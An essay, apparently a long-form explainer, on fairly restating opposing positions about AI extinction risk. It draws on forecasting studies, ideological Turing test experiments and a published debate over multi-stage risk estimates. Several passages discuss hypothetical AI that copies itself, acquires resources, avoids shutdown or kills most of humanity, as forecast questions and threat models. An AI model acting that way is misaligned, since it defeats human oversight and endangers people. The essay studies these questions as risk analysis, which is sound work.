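The search for cruxes did little better. The most promising question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

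This result isn't unique to AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who looked back on such projects said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and about 41% called it complicated. These are self-reports, mostly about disputes the parties could test together, so the AI case is harder, if anything. A restater therefore shouldn't take continued disagreement as a sign that he has the view wrong or that his opponent hasn't understood him.

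### What the sceptics turned out to believe

These sceptics would have rejected a restatement that began by calling AI overhyped, as an outsider's version probably would. Their median forecast was a 90% chance that "powerful AI," which outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, will exist by 2100. The concerned group's median was 88%.

The two groups were also fairly close on the long-term risk. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that at least one of a set of outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human wellbeing, would happen in the next thousand years. The median concerned participant gave 40%. The groups differed on timing, with the median sceptic giving a 7.6% chance before 2100 and the median concerned participant 35%. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future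 in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said it never would.

The sceptics expected the delay because they thought a long tail of important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that physical abilities would lag behind mental ones. They also thought societies might build powerful AI without deploying it widely (20.4%, against 4% for the concerned group). A restatement that leaves out timing, as the concerned group's headings did, misses much of the disagreement between the two sides.

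Many sceptics also objected to the idea that they weren't worried. One of them, Gus, wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another, Blake, put the other camp's label, "risk-concerned", in scare quotes because Blake felt concerned too. A third saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, since both are far too high. The sceptics' median forecast for AI killing more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100 was 1%, while the concerned group's was 32%.

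These sceptics volunteered for weeks of argument about AI, and most were superforecasters, so other sceptics may think differently. But the case shows that a restater can learn a lot by asking, since few people would have guessed from the 0.12% figure that many of these sceptics thought the risk was too high.

### Three corrections from the transcripts

Rosenberg and colleagues published some of the participants' exchanges, and several contain a restatement that its target corrected.

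In one exchange, Pascal, a concerned participant, noticed that his side thought AI was about as likely to kill nearly everyone as to kill 60% of people, while sceptics thought killing 60% was roughly ten times more likely. He asked whether this difference was about what AI could do or what it would want. Ike, a sceptic, replied that tracking down every survivor seemed a waste of time for something intelligent enough to kill 60% of us. Pascal restated this as the view that AI is significantly more likely to have both the capability and the intent to kill 60% of people than to kill nearly everyone, and that capability and intent matter about equally.

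Ike didn't accept the restatement. He argued that killing more than 60% of people must be more likely than killing 99.99%, because the first includes the second. He also argued that capability was essential but intent wasn't, since an AI that didn't care about us might kill us by accident with some chemical or biological tool. Pascal granted the point about inclusion but still couldn't see why capability should make much difference, because a system able to kill 60% would be smart enough to wait until it could kill everyone. Ike asked why anything that powerful would see the survivors as a threat. Pascal then realized he had misunderstood Ike, because he had been holding intent constant while Ike seemed to think that the intent to kill would decrease as capability grew.

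The published thread has no reply from Ike to this last version, but another sceptic, Kim, endorsed Ike's message and added that a more powerful AI has less need to exterminate us. It took three rounds to reach this version. If Pascal had stopped after one correction, his restatement would have been "capability matters more than intent," which is accurate but leaves out Ike's reason.

In the same thread Dean, also a sceptic, gave a 2.1% chance of AI killing 60% of people and a 1.5% chance of it killing everyone. Pascal calculated that Dean considered the smaller disaster about 40% more likely, and said his own ratio was fairly similar. Dean answered, "I am sure our absolute numbers are very different." Pascal's restatement was correct, but anyone who read only that would think the two agreed.

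A second correction concerned a piece arguing that regularisation, a standard technique in training AI, defeats the older argument from instrumental convergence. The piece targeted the story of an AI that is told to make paperclips, misunderstands, and turns the world into paperclips. Wesley replied that most of it attacked a view that machine learning researchers worried about AI "basically don't hold," and linked to a paper by three researchers who do worry. When Wesley asked whether the paper told a significantly different story, Dean agreed that it didn't focus on narrow systems like the paperclip maker. Dean still thought that the paper didn't tie the problems together or show how they would lead to catastrophe. The correction didn't persuade Dean, but it gave him a different argument to criticise.

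The third comes from a video call. Wesley compared AI progress to a car that keeps speeding up because its accelerator is stuck, while the driver keeps steering. Wesley thought the driver would almost certainly crash. In Wesley's version, the sceptic points out that the driver hasn't crashed yet and predicts that this will continue. Blake thought the analogy was valid up to a point and said a crash wouldn't be surprising, but doubted a confident prediction that the car would crash "between mile marker 1 and 1.1," meaning before 2100.

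Blake then offered his own restatement, suggesting that people focus on this century because they happen to live in it. Wesley rejected that, saying that the argument depended on evidence that something far more capable than humans was about to appear, and that the century itself didn't matter much. Each had attributed the other's view to a habit (extrapolating the past, or thinking one's own time is special), and each replied with a reason for his own view.

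A moderator can help by asking a question that neither side has thought of. The former poker player Liv Boeree has tried a similar format in public, an "anti-debate" on AI policy in which Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on AI 2027, and the policy writer Dean Ball had to steelman each other's views. A holder who is present can quickly correct a mistake. But asking speakers to steelman a view encourages them to improve it, so the holder needs to tell the audience whether the improved version is still his view.

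### What a refusal can mean

When a holder says "that isn't my view," the restater may have made a mistake, or the problem may be with the holder. Each needs a different remedy, so it is worth finding out which it is.

The simplest reason for a holder to reject a restatement is that the restater misread them. In that case, the holder can point to a particular sentence in the restatement and to something they said earlier that contradicts it. Other holders usually make the same correction. Wesley's complaint about paperclips was like this, and he could cite a paper to support it. The restater should fix the sentence and thank the holder.

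If the restater has weakened the conclusion, the holder will often accept every step of the argument but object to a hedge, a number or the scope of the claim. She may have said "likely" where the restatement says "may be likely," or "we will probably die" where it says "we should take precautions." Asking her for a probability usually settles how strong her claim is. Weakening the conclusion is the first mistake to check for when restating the view of someone who expects catastrophe. A restater can also weaken a sceptic's claim, for example by turning "the argument for AI risk is unsound" into "AI risk is low but deserves more research."

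If a restatement gets the holder's conclusion right but her reasons wrong, she will agree with the conclusion and say "but that's not why." The restater can check by asking her whether she would change her mind if the reason he gave turned out to be false. For example, a well-read concerned person might base the FRI sceptics' case on technical objections to instrumental convergence. Some sceptics did raise such objections, but many distrusted long theoretical arguments about the future, and Gus had decided at college that such thought experiments deserve a lot of scepticism. Refuting the technical objections would have done little to change his mind. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that concerned readers may be disappointed to find few specific refutations in the study.

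Sometimes the holder objects only to the wording. She offers a replacement sentence that commits her to nothing different, and she answers every follow-up question the same way under either sentence. The restater may as well use her words. But he should ask before deciding that a word doesn't matter. Gus described the danger as one of "sentience" and then added that you might just call it independent agency. Without that remark, a restater could easily have written that Gus feared only conscious machines, and a critic might have written pages about consciousness.

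The holder may also reject a restatement because she has changed her position since writing the text it is based on. She can usually say when she changed it and why. During the eight weeks of the FRI study, one concerned participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because the public had started to take the risk seriously. Quoting the 60% in June would have given the participant's April view, not the current one. The restater should therefore date the restatement and report both figures. If the holder denies ever having held the earlier view but it appears in her text, the restater should quote the text.

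The hardest case is a holder who doesn't see a premise her own argument depends on. Nora goes from "nobody can check what it wants" to "it will probably kill us." That step needs another premise, such as the claim that most goals an AI might have would lead it to kill people. If Ana adds this premise, Nora may rightly object that she never said it. Ana should then take it out and ask Nora how she reaches her conclusion without it. If Nora has another route, Ana misread her. If she has none and still keeps the conclusion, her argument needs that premise or something like it, and Ana can write, "Nora doesn't claim this, but I don't see how her argument works without it."

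Asking about a hypothetical case can reveal such a premise without a quarrel. Flint, a sceptic in the FRI study, thought extinction was unlikely because an AI would have to consider us worth "maximum persistent effort to extinguish." Pascal asked whether it would matter if an AI could do it with less than 0.1% of its resources, and Flint said that would sway him. Both could then see that Flint's view depended on extermination taking a lot of an AI's resources.

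The answers to these questions are only as reliable as the holder's knowledge of her own mind, which is limited. The researchers asked concerned participants how they would react if AIs killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. When participants spent ten minutes on the question, they considered this among the most alarming things that could happen. When they spent an hour on it, the median participant expected to be less worried about existential catastrophe after such events, though answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also often said that new policies wouldn't change their forecasts much, but a few later lowered their forecasts because of policy news. A holder's first answer about what her view depends on is worth checking a week later.

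### Why acceptance can mislead

Holders may accept a restatement too readily. Someone will often accept one that makes her sound more careful and better informed than she is, especially if she has just read it and has never put the view that way herself. The sign is that she changes nothing, which is rare when people read a paragraph about their own beliefs attentively. One safeguard is to ask her to state her view in two or three sentences before she sees the restatement. Another is to send her a polished version and a cruder one closer to her own words, and ask which she would have written. She may think the polished version is the better argument but still say that the crude one is hers.

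Holders may also accept a restatement because it is vague. One of the sceptics' summaries of the concerned case was "Powerful technology that people understand poorly is inherently risky." Concerned participants would probably agree with it, but so would most of the sceptics. If people on both sides accept a sentence as their own view, it doesn't describe what they disagree about. The restater can test for this by showing the restatement to somebody on the other side and asking what they would reject in it.

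A holder who accepts the restatement may also belong to a camp that disagrees within itself. By the end of the FRI study, forecasts ranged from 2.4% to 55% in the concerned group and from 0.0001% to 2% among the sceptics, whose highest forecast was 20,000 times their lowest. Members of each camp also disagreed about what the evidence would mean. If METR found that models could copy themselves and avoid shutdown, some concerned participants would be more worried, because dangerous AI would be closer than they thought. Others would be a little less worried, because the finding would show that the tests work. The concerned group split five to six on whether the world economy growing by more than 15% in a single year would make catastrophe more or less likely.

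A writer who asks one concerned person whether "concerned people would see rapid growth as a warning" is accurate has nearly even odds of hearing yes, and the next person may well say no. If someone accepts the restatement, it is accurate for that person and should be attributed to them by name. Rosenberg and colleagues similarly wrote of their own groups that they seemed to be measuring many sets of views about AI risk, not two.

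## Testing a restatement on blind readers

A holder who knows that an opponent wrote a restatement may approve it to be polite, or hunt for faults because she distrusts him. The opponent can avoid both problems by mixing his text with texts that holders wrote, and showing them to other holders who don't know which is which. This turns the ideological Turing test (ITT) into an experiment, and researchers have run versions of it on veganism, Brexit, vaccines and American party politics.

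The philosopher Michael Hannon, in *Empathetic Understanding and Deliberative Democracy* (2020), calls the ITT the "political Turing test" and lets the impostor either answer questions or write an essay. A Democrat who writes that Republicans voted for Donald Trump "because they are stupid" fails. Hannon wants citizens to understand each other's goals from the other person's point of view, even if they disagree. He concedes that the test isn't a perfect criterion of understanding, but it lets us check whether people who boast that they understand their opponents really do.

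The judges should hold the view being restated, as in Bryan Caplan's original proposal. Hannon suggests a neutral judge, or perhaps a political adversary, but a neutral judge is a poor choice for AI risk. Someone who knows the case for concern about AI only from headlines will accept a text that resembles the headlines, so a restatement about killer robots might pass.

The organiser also has to decide whether to ask the judges if a text is genuine or if they agree with it, because the answers can differ. Suppose Ben shows his paragraph about the one-in-twenty chance to people who think, as Nora does, that AI will probably kill everyone. Most would probably agree with it, because they also think that companies are racing ahead and that a one-in-twenty chance would be reason enough to stop. But if he asks whether the writer shares their view, they may hesitate, since someone who expects disaster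 has little need to argue from such a small chance.

### Asking holders whether they agree

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) used the agreement question in *The Ideological Turing Test*. They recruited 600 writers, 100 from each side of three topics: veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each writer gave three reasons for their own position and three for the opposite one. To give the opposite reasons, a vegan, for example, imagined chatting with someone who isn't vegan and wrote down what that person might say. Brand and colleagues wanted to know whether people are familiar with the reasons the other side actually gives, so they deliberately didn't ask for *good* reasons.

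They then recruited 1,200 other people, 200 from each side, to rate the reasons. Each rater read 60 reasons without being told who wrote them, and marked their agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Each reason got ratings from ten people on each side.

Brand and colleagues used two passing marks. On the absolute criterion, an imitation passed if a holder rated it 6 or 7, meaning "agree" or "strongly agree." For the relative criterion, they took the average rating that holders gave to reasons from their own side and rounded it to the nearest point on the scale. An imitation passed if a holder rated it at least that high. These were the pass rates:

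| Writers | Side they imitated | Absolute | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans | Non-vegans | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans | Vegans | 71% | 71% |
| Vaccine opponents | Vaccine supporters | 54% | 54% |
| Vaccine supporters | Vaccine opponents | 49% | 54% |
| Leavers | Remainers | 46% | 64% |
| Remainers | Leavers | 44% | 66% |

The vegans' result depends almost entirely on the criterion. A result of 32% suggests that vegans have little idea why other people eat meat, while 71% suggests that they understand it as well as non-vegans understand vegans. Both columns use the same reasons and ratings.

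The gap comes from the non-vegan raters. They gave the reasons written by real non-vegans an average of only 4.49, so the threshold for the relative criterion was 4, "neither agree nor disagree." The vegans' imitations averaged 4.46, so non-vegans found them about as acceptable as the genuine reasons but were lukewarm about both. Vegans gave their own side's reasons an average of 6.00, so the threshold for imitating a vegan was the same under either criterion.

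The criterion also affects whether the results look like good evidence that understanding and respect go together. On the absolute criterion, 44% of those who failed in the veganism study disagreed that their opponents were immoral, compared with 70% of those who passed. On the relative criterion, the shares were 56% and 58%.

The relative criterion is better for judging a restatement because it shows whether the restatement does as well as the holders' own words. But it is very easy to meet when the holders don't care much about their own side's arguments. Most non-vegans just eat meat, without ever having adopted non-veganism as a position. Similarly, a panel of "people who aren't worried about AI" would probably include many who have never thought much about the subject. They might be as indifferent to a genuine sceptical argument as to an imitation, in which case almost any restatement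 of scepticism would pass. An organiser should recruit sceptics who can say why they are sceptics.

### What the researchers edited out

Brand and colleagues edited the reasons before anyone rated them. Some writers had used the third person, so "they might be scared of needles" became "I am scared of needles." Many had also added sarcastic or derogatory remarks, which the researchers removed. One writer had called vaccine opponents idiots for thinking they would become magnetic or have trackers in them. In the edited version, the speaker sincerely expects this.

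The editing makes sense if the aim is to measure whether people know the other side's reasons, because the raters would otherwise have spotted the impostors by their tone. It also fits Rob Bensinger's view that an ITT should be about someone's beliefs and reasoning rather than their way of speaking. But it means the pass rates don't measure how often people could have fooled their opponents unaided. The editing also kept the raters from seeing any sneering, which is evidence about how well a writer can take the other side's perspective.

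Anyone who tests a restatement of an AI risk position has to decide how to handle jargon. Many people worried about AI use terms like "p(doom)," their estimate of the probability of catastrophe. A sceptic who has learned these terms may pass the test without understanding the argument, while an economist who understands it may fail because he writes like an economist. The best solution is probably to have one editor put all the texts, genuine and imitated, into plain English, and then ask each writer whether the edited version still says what they meant.

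### Does studying the other side help?

Brand and colleagues expected people to do better if they often researched the topic, or often discussed it with people who disagreed with them. They found no evidence for either. In the veganism study, people who did more of both were less likely to pass the absolute criterion. This may only be because vegans research and discuss veganism more than other people, and also had the harder side to imitate on that criterion. The researchers point out that these self-reports are unreliable, and that time spent on a topic doesn't show how varied someone's sources are.

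Reading may matter more for AI risk than it did for Brexit. Almost everyone in Britain had heard the main arguments about Brexit many times, so extra reading may have added little. The arguments about AI risk are less familiar, and a restater who has read none of them will probably do badly. But the result does undermine the common defence that someone must understand the other side because he has been arguing with them for years.

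### Asking holders who is pretending

In 2019 the psychologist Adam Mastroianni and his colleagues Jason Dana and Kris Nichols asked 902 Democrats and Republicans to write at least 100 words beginning "I'm a Republican because..." or "I'm a Democrat because..." They assigned the prompts at random, so about half of the writers had to pretend. Writers earned a bonus if most readers believed them. They describe the experiment in Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*.

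Another 746 Democrats and Republicans each read 16 statements and guessed whether each was real or fake, with a bonus for accuracy. They did no better than chance. Democrats couldn't tell real Democrats from Republicans pretending to be Democrats, and Republicans did equally badly with their own side. Readers also rated the fake statements as just as partisan as the real ones, so the impostors hadn't given themselves away by sounding lukewarm. Strong partisans were as good at pretending as moderates were, and writers couldn't predict how well their own statements would do.

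Mastroianni and colleagues conclude that the two parties understand each other about as well as they understand themselves. But the result may also arise because readers are bad at this task. They said "real" too often, and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. They were also no better at judging statements from their own party than from the other, although they should know their own party better. If holders are no better than outsiders at recognising their own side's views in 100 words, a restater whose version they accept as real has learned less than he might think.

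Kris Nichols trained a statistical model that told real statements from fake ones correctly about 70% of the time, and a later version did better. The impostors had therefore left traces that human readers missed. But those traces could be differences in sentence length or in how often people mention their families, so the model's success doesn't prove that the impostors had misunderstood anyone.

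Mike Yeomans got a less encouraging result in *The straw man effect* (2022), where he paid partisans to describe the most common arguments for and against ObamaCare. Mastroianni and colleagues report that his participants weren't good at pretending to support or oppose it, and suggest that the issue may matter. Everybody knows roughly what the two parties stand for, they argue, but fewer people could explain a health insurance law from both sides. The case for AI catastrophe is probably more like the law, because it depends on several steps that most people have never heard.

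A third experiment, sometimes raised as evidence about ITTs, tested whether taking part in one made students less hostile to people who disagreed with them and changed their minds. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) had 203 students defend either their own view or the opposite one, in writing or in an online debate. Judges then said who had argued best and who was pretending, and a student had to do well on both to win. The exercise reduced hostility and changed minds to some extent. Students who wrote for the opposite side moved towards it by 0.91 standard deviations, and most of that shift remained weeks later. Whether the judges believed a student made no reliable difference to these effects. The study doesn't show how accurately anyone restated a view, but it suggests that a restater who works hard on an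 imitation may come away somewhat persuaded by it.

### Language models as impostors and judges

Mastroianni's experiment took place before ChatGPT made it easy for writers to produce a fluent statement in seconds. Language models are also now good at passing for people. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had interrogators chat with a human and a machine at the same time. According to *Who are you?* (2026), interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games when it was told to adopt a persona. But they were looking for a machine, and nobody asked them whether it had stated anyone's ideology correctly.

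A search in October 2026 found no study from 2025 or 2026 in which a language model wrote as a holder of a contested view and people who held that view judged the result blind. AI companies have come closest with tests of political balance. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic instructs its model Claude to be able to "pass the Ideological Turing Test" when it describes opposing views. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated evaluation of whether models treat opposing viewpoints even-handedly, on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%. The graders were also language models, so the evaluation did not test whether conservatives or progressives thought Claude had described their views correctly.

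The graders could also disagree. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports a check on 250 prompts with a second grader, OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one was polite and neutral but hadn't done what the user asked. Mastroianni and colleagues had a similar problem in May 2024 when they gave 48 of their political statements to ChatGPT. It was even more credulous than the human readers, and accepted an obviously sarcastic statement as real. Those models are old, and newer ones may judge better, but an organiser who wants to replace holders with a model should first check that it can tell genuine statements from imitations on the same topic.

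If the organiser wants to know whether a particular sceptic understands the concerned position, she has to forbid the use of chatbots. If she only wants to know whether a restatement is accurate, it doesn't matter who or what wrote it.

### A small test for an AI risk position

The same search found no blind test of a restatement of an AI risk position. People preparing for AI risk debates do practise arguing as their opponent, but the opponent's allies don't judge the imitation blind. The eight-week study by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) came closest, but its researchers did the comparing themselves.

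A test needn't be expensive. Suppose a sceptic has written a restatement of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. The organiser asks ten people who hold this view to explain, in about 300 words, why they expect this and what would change their minds. The sceptic answers the same questions as if he held the view. An editor then evens out the spelling, length and jargon, as described above.

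The organiser next recruits judges who hold the view and haven't seen any of the texts. She should screen them by asking for a probability, because the label "concerned" is too broad. Forecasts within the FRI study's concerned group differed so much that someone at the bottom of the range would be a poor judge of what someone at the top would say. Each judge reads two texts in random order, the sceptic's and one of the ten genuine ones, and picks the one they think an impostor wrote. Similarly, in Alan Turing's original game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a woman and with a man pretending to be her.

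Mastroianni's readers were too ready to believe that a text was real. Showing the texts in pairs avoids this problem, because a judge can't call both real. It also sets a baseline, since about half the judges will pick the right text by luck if they can't tell the difference. Rotating the ten genuine texts keeps one badly written text from spoiling the whole result.

The number of judges matters a great deal. If the true share of judges who pick correctly is *p* and there are *n* judges, the 95% margin of error is about

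1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

At *p* = 0.5, the margin of error is 22 percentage points for 20 judges and 10 points for 100. If 10 of 20 judges pick the impostor, the result looks like a perfect pass, but it is compatible with a true rate from 28% to 72%. If 50 of 100 do, the range is 40% to 60%. The 11 concerned participants in the FRI study would have given a margin of about 30 points.

Suppose a restatement has a flaw that lets 70% of holders pick it out. With 20 judges, the organiser might decide in advance that the restatement fails if at least 15 pick it out, which would happen only about once in 50 tests if everyone were guessing. This test would catch the flaw only about 42% of the time. With 100 judges, the equivalent threshold is 61, and the test would catch the flaw about 98% of the time.

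A test with 20 judges can therefore expose a terrible restatement but can't show that one is good. A restater who can find only 20 willing people who hold the position may do better to ask them all what is wrong with the text, as in an ordinary endorsement check.

The organiser should also choose the passing mark before collecting any answers, as Brand and colleagues did with both of theirs. A reasonable rule for 100 judges is that the restatement passes if the top of the range is no higher than 60%, meaning at most 50 judges picked it out, and fails if at least 61 did. A count from 51 to 60 is inconclusive, and the organiser should say so. She should recruit more judges only if she planned for that in advance, because otherwise she could keep adding judges until she got the result she wanted.

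She also needs to know that the judges can spot a bad restatement. After the first pair, she can give each judge a second pair, with a genuine text and a crude imitation, such as one saying that AI will become conscious and hate us for enslaving it. If most judges can't pick out the crude one, they weren't paying attention or the task is too hard for them, and the restatement's success in the first round means little. The crude pair has to come second so that it doesn't teach the judges what to look for.

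### What a pass leaves open

A reader of Mastroianni's results objected that the experiment wasn't really a Turing test. Anyone can write "I am a Republican," the reader argued, and no judge could tell from that sentence whether it was true, so a paragraph may not be very different. The impostor needs to face questions about why he holds the view and what he makes of the evidence against it. A restatement such as "AI is moving too fast, and nobody knows how to control it" would pass for the same reason. It leaves out how an uncontrolled system ends up killing everyone, which outsiders tend to get wrong.

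Follow-up questions would help, and the question about what would change the writer's mind is an easier substitute. A sceptic who has learned only the slogans may say he would relax if companies promised to be careful. Yudkowsky wouldn't, because he thinks nobody knows how to make such a system safe, however careful they are. But Mastroianni and colleagues warn that longer texts and live questions may not make impostors easier to catch. Real believers may also struggle to write a thousand convincing words, and everybody may look suspicious under questioning. This is another reason to ask genuine holders the same questions.

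Agreement is even weaker evidence than a successful disguise, because people agree with many reasons that have nothing to do with why they hold a view. The non-vegans in Brand's study rated reasons *for* veganism 4.55 on average, slightly higher than the 4.49 they gave reasons against it. They presumably accepted some of the case for veganism and still ate meat. Similarly, a sceptic could focus his restatement on the danger that terrorists will use AI to design a virus. Nearly all concerned people would agree that this is a danger, but many of them would expect catastrophe even without terrorists.

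Agreement ratings also don't show what a restatement has left out. Concerned raters would probably have rated the FRI sceptics' summary of the concerned case highly, even though it lacked the argument about how many things must go right. To catch such omissions, the organiser can ask judges to name the most important reason for their view before they read anything, then check whether the restatement contains it.

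Passing the test also doesn't justify attributing the text to a particular person. If 100 people who expect AI to kill everyone can't distinguish a restater's text from their own side's, he can write that it reads to people with this view like their allies' writing, but not that Yudkowsky believes it. Yudkowsky may hold the same conclusion for reasons that most of the judges have never considered.

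A restatement can fail the test even if every claim in it is right. One person who tried the online version of Mastroianni's experiment identified a genuine statement because it was long and rambling and included a very specific local anecdote. A careful restatement is usually short and tidy, and judges may recognise it for that reason. So the organiser should ask the judges who guessed correctly how they could tell. If they point to the style, the restater may have the view right. If several of them point to the same claim, the restater should ask someone who holds the view what that claim should be.

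## Judging whether the restated argument is stronger

A restatement can satisfy its holders and still contain a bad argument, as Ana's account of Nora's view did. Someone who wants to know whether the conclusion is true will try to improve the argument, and then has to decide whether the new version really is stronger. He can change an argument in three ways:

- He can claim less. The reasons stay the same but the conclusion becomes more modest, such as "AI might kill us all" in place of "AI will probably kill us all."
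- He can replace the reasons and keep the conclusion.
- He can add reasons, so that the conclusion still has support if one of them fails.

Ben made two of these changes at once when he lowered the chance to one in twenty and added that a mistake might be impossible to undo. If readers find his version more convincing, nobody can tell which change convinced them. A restater can find out by making one change at a time.

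### Why claiming less always looks like an improvement

If one statement entails another, the second is at least as probable as the first. For example, "AI will kill everyone by 2100" entails "AI will kill at least a billion people by 2100." In every future where the first is true, the second is true too, and the second is also true in some futures where a few billion people survive. So

P(at least a billion die) = P(everyone dies) + P(at least a billion die, but not everyone).

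The last term can't be negative, so the modest claim is at least as probable as the bold one. The same goes for claims about risk, because if the risk is 81%, it is also at least 10%.

A restater who judges an argument by how easy its conclusion is to believe will count each weakening of the conclusion as an improvement. Repeated weakening eventually produces "AI will either kill everyone or it won't," which is certainly true but useless because it doesn't indicate how likely either outcome is.

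Restating a position as a weaker claim does have one legitimate use. A sceptic who shows that the risk is below 10% has also shown that it isn't 81%, so refuting the weaker claim achieves more. But he has to refute the claim itself, not just one argument for it, because someone who says 81% may have other reasons. And a reader who comes to accept 10% hasn't accepted 81%, although he may well think that the more pessimistic person had a point.

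### An invented example with numbers

Petra thinks AI will probably kill everyone, and her argument has four steps. Companies will build AI far more capable than people. It will have goals that conflict with our survival. Nobody will notice and correct this in time. The system will then manage to kill everyone. She thinks that all four steps have to happen, and that each has a 95% chance if the earlier ones have happened. That gives

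0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81.

Tom wants to restate her argument. He finds each step only fairly likely and gives it 60%, so his result is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13.

Tom can't defend "probably" with that, so he writes, "Petra's argument, at its strongest, is that there is at least a 10% risk of extinction." Petra agrees that the risk is at least 10%. But Tom disagrees with her about all four steps, and his sentence presents that disagreement as an improvement to her wording. His own conclusion isn't very secure either, because if he gave each step 55%, the result would be about 9%, below his 10% minimum.

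The change also affects what Petra can ask governments to do. Suppose that the loss if everyone dies scores 100, and that the cost of a policy goes on the same scale. A policy is then worth having if the risk it removes, multiplied by 100, is larger than its cost. Here are three policies with invented figures:

| Demand | Share of the risk it removes | Cost | Benefit at 81% risk | Benefit at 13% risk | Worth it if the risk is above |
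|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside safety tests before release | 10% | 0.5 | 8.1 | 1.3 | 5% |
| A large research programme on controlling AI | 20% | 2 | 16.2 | 2.6 | 10% |
| A worldwide halt to training the largest models | 90% | 30 | 73 | 12 | 33% |

The safety tests are still easily justified after Tom's change. The research programme is barely justified, and at exactly 10% it only breaks even. The halt, which may be the only one of the three that Petra cares about, is no longer justified. She would vote for the tests, but on her figures they reduce the risk only from 81% to 73%, so she wouldn't regard a law that required only the tests as a partial victory.

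These results depend heavily on how bad the halt would be, which people estimate very differently. Someone who thinks extinction also destroys the lives of all future generations might consider ten years without new models a tiny loss in comparison. If the halt were a loss of 3 on this scale, it would be worth having at any risk above about 3%, and Petra's main demand would still be justified under Tom's estimate. So before Tom says his version supports less drastic policies, he needs to ask her how bad she thinks a delay would be.

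He should also check why he doubts the first step. If he gave it 60% because he expects governments to stop the companies, he can't use the low total as an argument against stopping them. Without that step, the risk if companies do build the system is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 22%.

### How a published estimate reached 2.6%

The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog made a calculation like Tom's in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. He gave a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents, 70% that ordinary training makes them safe enough, 70% that better methods work if it doesn't, 60% that a near miss leads people to shut the systems down, and 20% that the systems couldn't defeat humanity anyway. Each figure assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. The chance that all five fail is

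0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026.

Unlike Tom, he presented this as his own estimate. He also thought a 2.6% chance of such a disaster was insane, and encouraged readers to work on preventing it.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher who shares the book's pessimism, answers him in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. His main objection is that the argument commits what Yudkowsky named the multiple stage fallacy, which makes almost anything look improbable by dividing it into stages. Someone making this mistake may not update enough on the assumption that the earlier stages have happened, may overlook other routes to the same outcome, or may give every stage a middling probability. Harms shows that dividing an outcome into stages can also make it look likely. A 99% chance that humanity survives superintelligence in each of the next hundred years sounds like a cautious estimate, but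 it implies a 63% chance of dying at some point in that period.

The reviewer knew about the fallacy and replied that he had conditioned each stage on the others. He added that people also make the opposite mistake, forgetting that an argument needs several things to be true at once. Both of them have a point, so Tom could go wrong by multiplying or by refusing to multiply. He can check for the fallacy by dividing the steps differently. If he split each of Petra's four steps in two and still gave every piece 60%, her argument would fall from 13% to under 2%, although nothing about AI had changed. If his total drops like this, he probably chose 60% because he didn't know, and he should go back and think about each step.

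This also affects how adding reasons works. Adding another step to the chain makes the conclusion less probable, even when the extra detail makes the story more convincing. Adding another *route* makes it more probable. Harms complains that the five stages leave routes out, such as people using a superintelligence as a weapon. The reviewer discusses this danger separately and puts it at 8%. If Tom gave it an 8% chance in the futures where Petra's four steps don't all happen, his total would be

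0.13 + 0.87 × 0.08 ≈ 0.20.

Tom can honestly get from 13% to 20% by adding a reason. But that reason involves a system under somebody's control, while Petra fears one that nobody controls. If Tom adds it to her argument, he has to say that part of the 20% comes from a different danger, which may need different policies.

Harms also thinks the reviewer misjudged the book's aim, which was to argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods, not that readers should be more than 90% sure of this. Harms even says that a non-expert who reads one short book and ends up as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares has probably made an error. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the book's website, they deny that the title expresses complete certainty, but they call AI killing everyone "overwhelmingly more likely" than its keeping us alive.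 So a restater who softens the title because it sounds too certain is correcting a claim of certainty they don't make, and softening it to "at least a 10% risk" drops their claim about how likely that outcome is.

The choice of number also changes the advice. The reviewer worried that readers who expect to die will conclude that a ban is the only thing worth trying, while on his own figures alignment research looks hugely important. Harms answers that Yudkowsky and Soares want the research too. In his view, the question is whether the present effort is enough or whether companies need to slow down sharply until researchers are less confused. The invented table leaves this out because it treats the research programme and the halt as separate options. If the research needs ten years and the companies need three, the halt gives the research time to work.

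### Replacing a reason that was fine already

Harms also came close to refuting a premise that the reviewer didn't hold. The reviewer had written that companies might get safe systems "by default" through enough RLHF, a training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers. Harms objected that companies might not use RLHF in any important way to build superintelligence. Another reader, 1a3orn, said the reviewer had probably meant current alignment methods in general, and the reviewer confirmed this when Harms asked.

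If Harms had been writing a steelman, he might have replaced "RLHF" with "current alignment methods" and thought he had improved the argument, when he had only found out what the reviewer meant. Before replacing a reason that looks weak, a restater should ask what the holder means by it, because the holder may already have the stronger version in mind.

### The argument from a tiny chance of extinction

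Many people think the best case for concern about AI is that extinction would be so bad that even a tiny chance of it justifies action. This argument claims so little that a sceptic has to show the chance is practically zero, which makes it look hard to refute.

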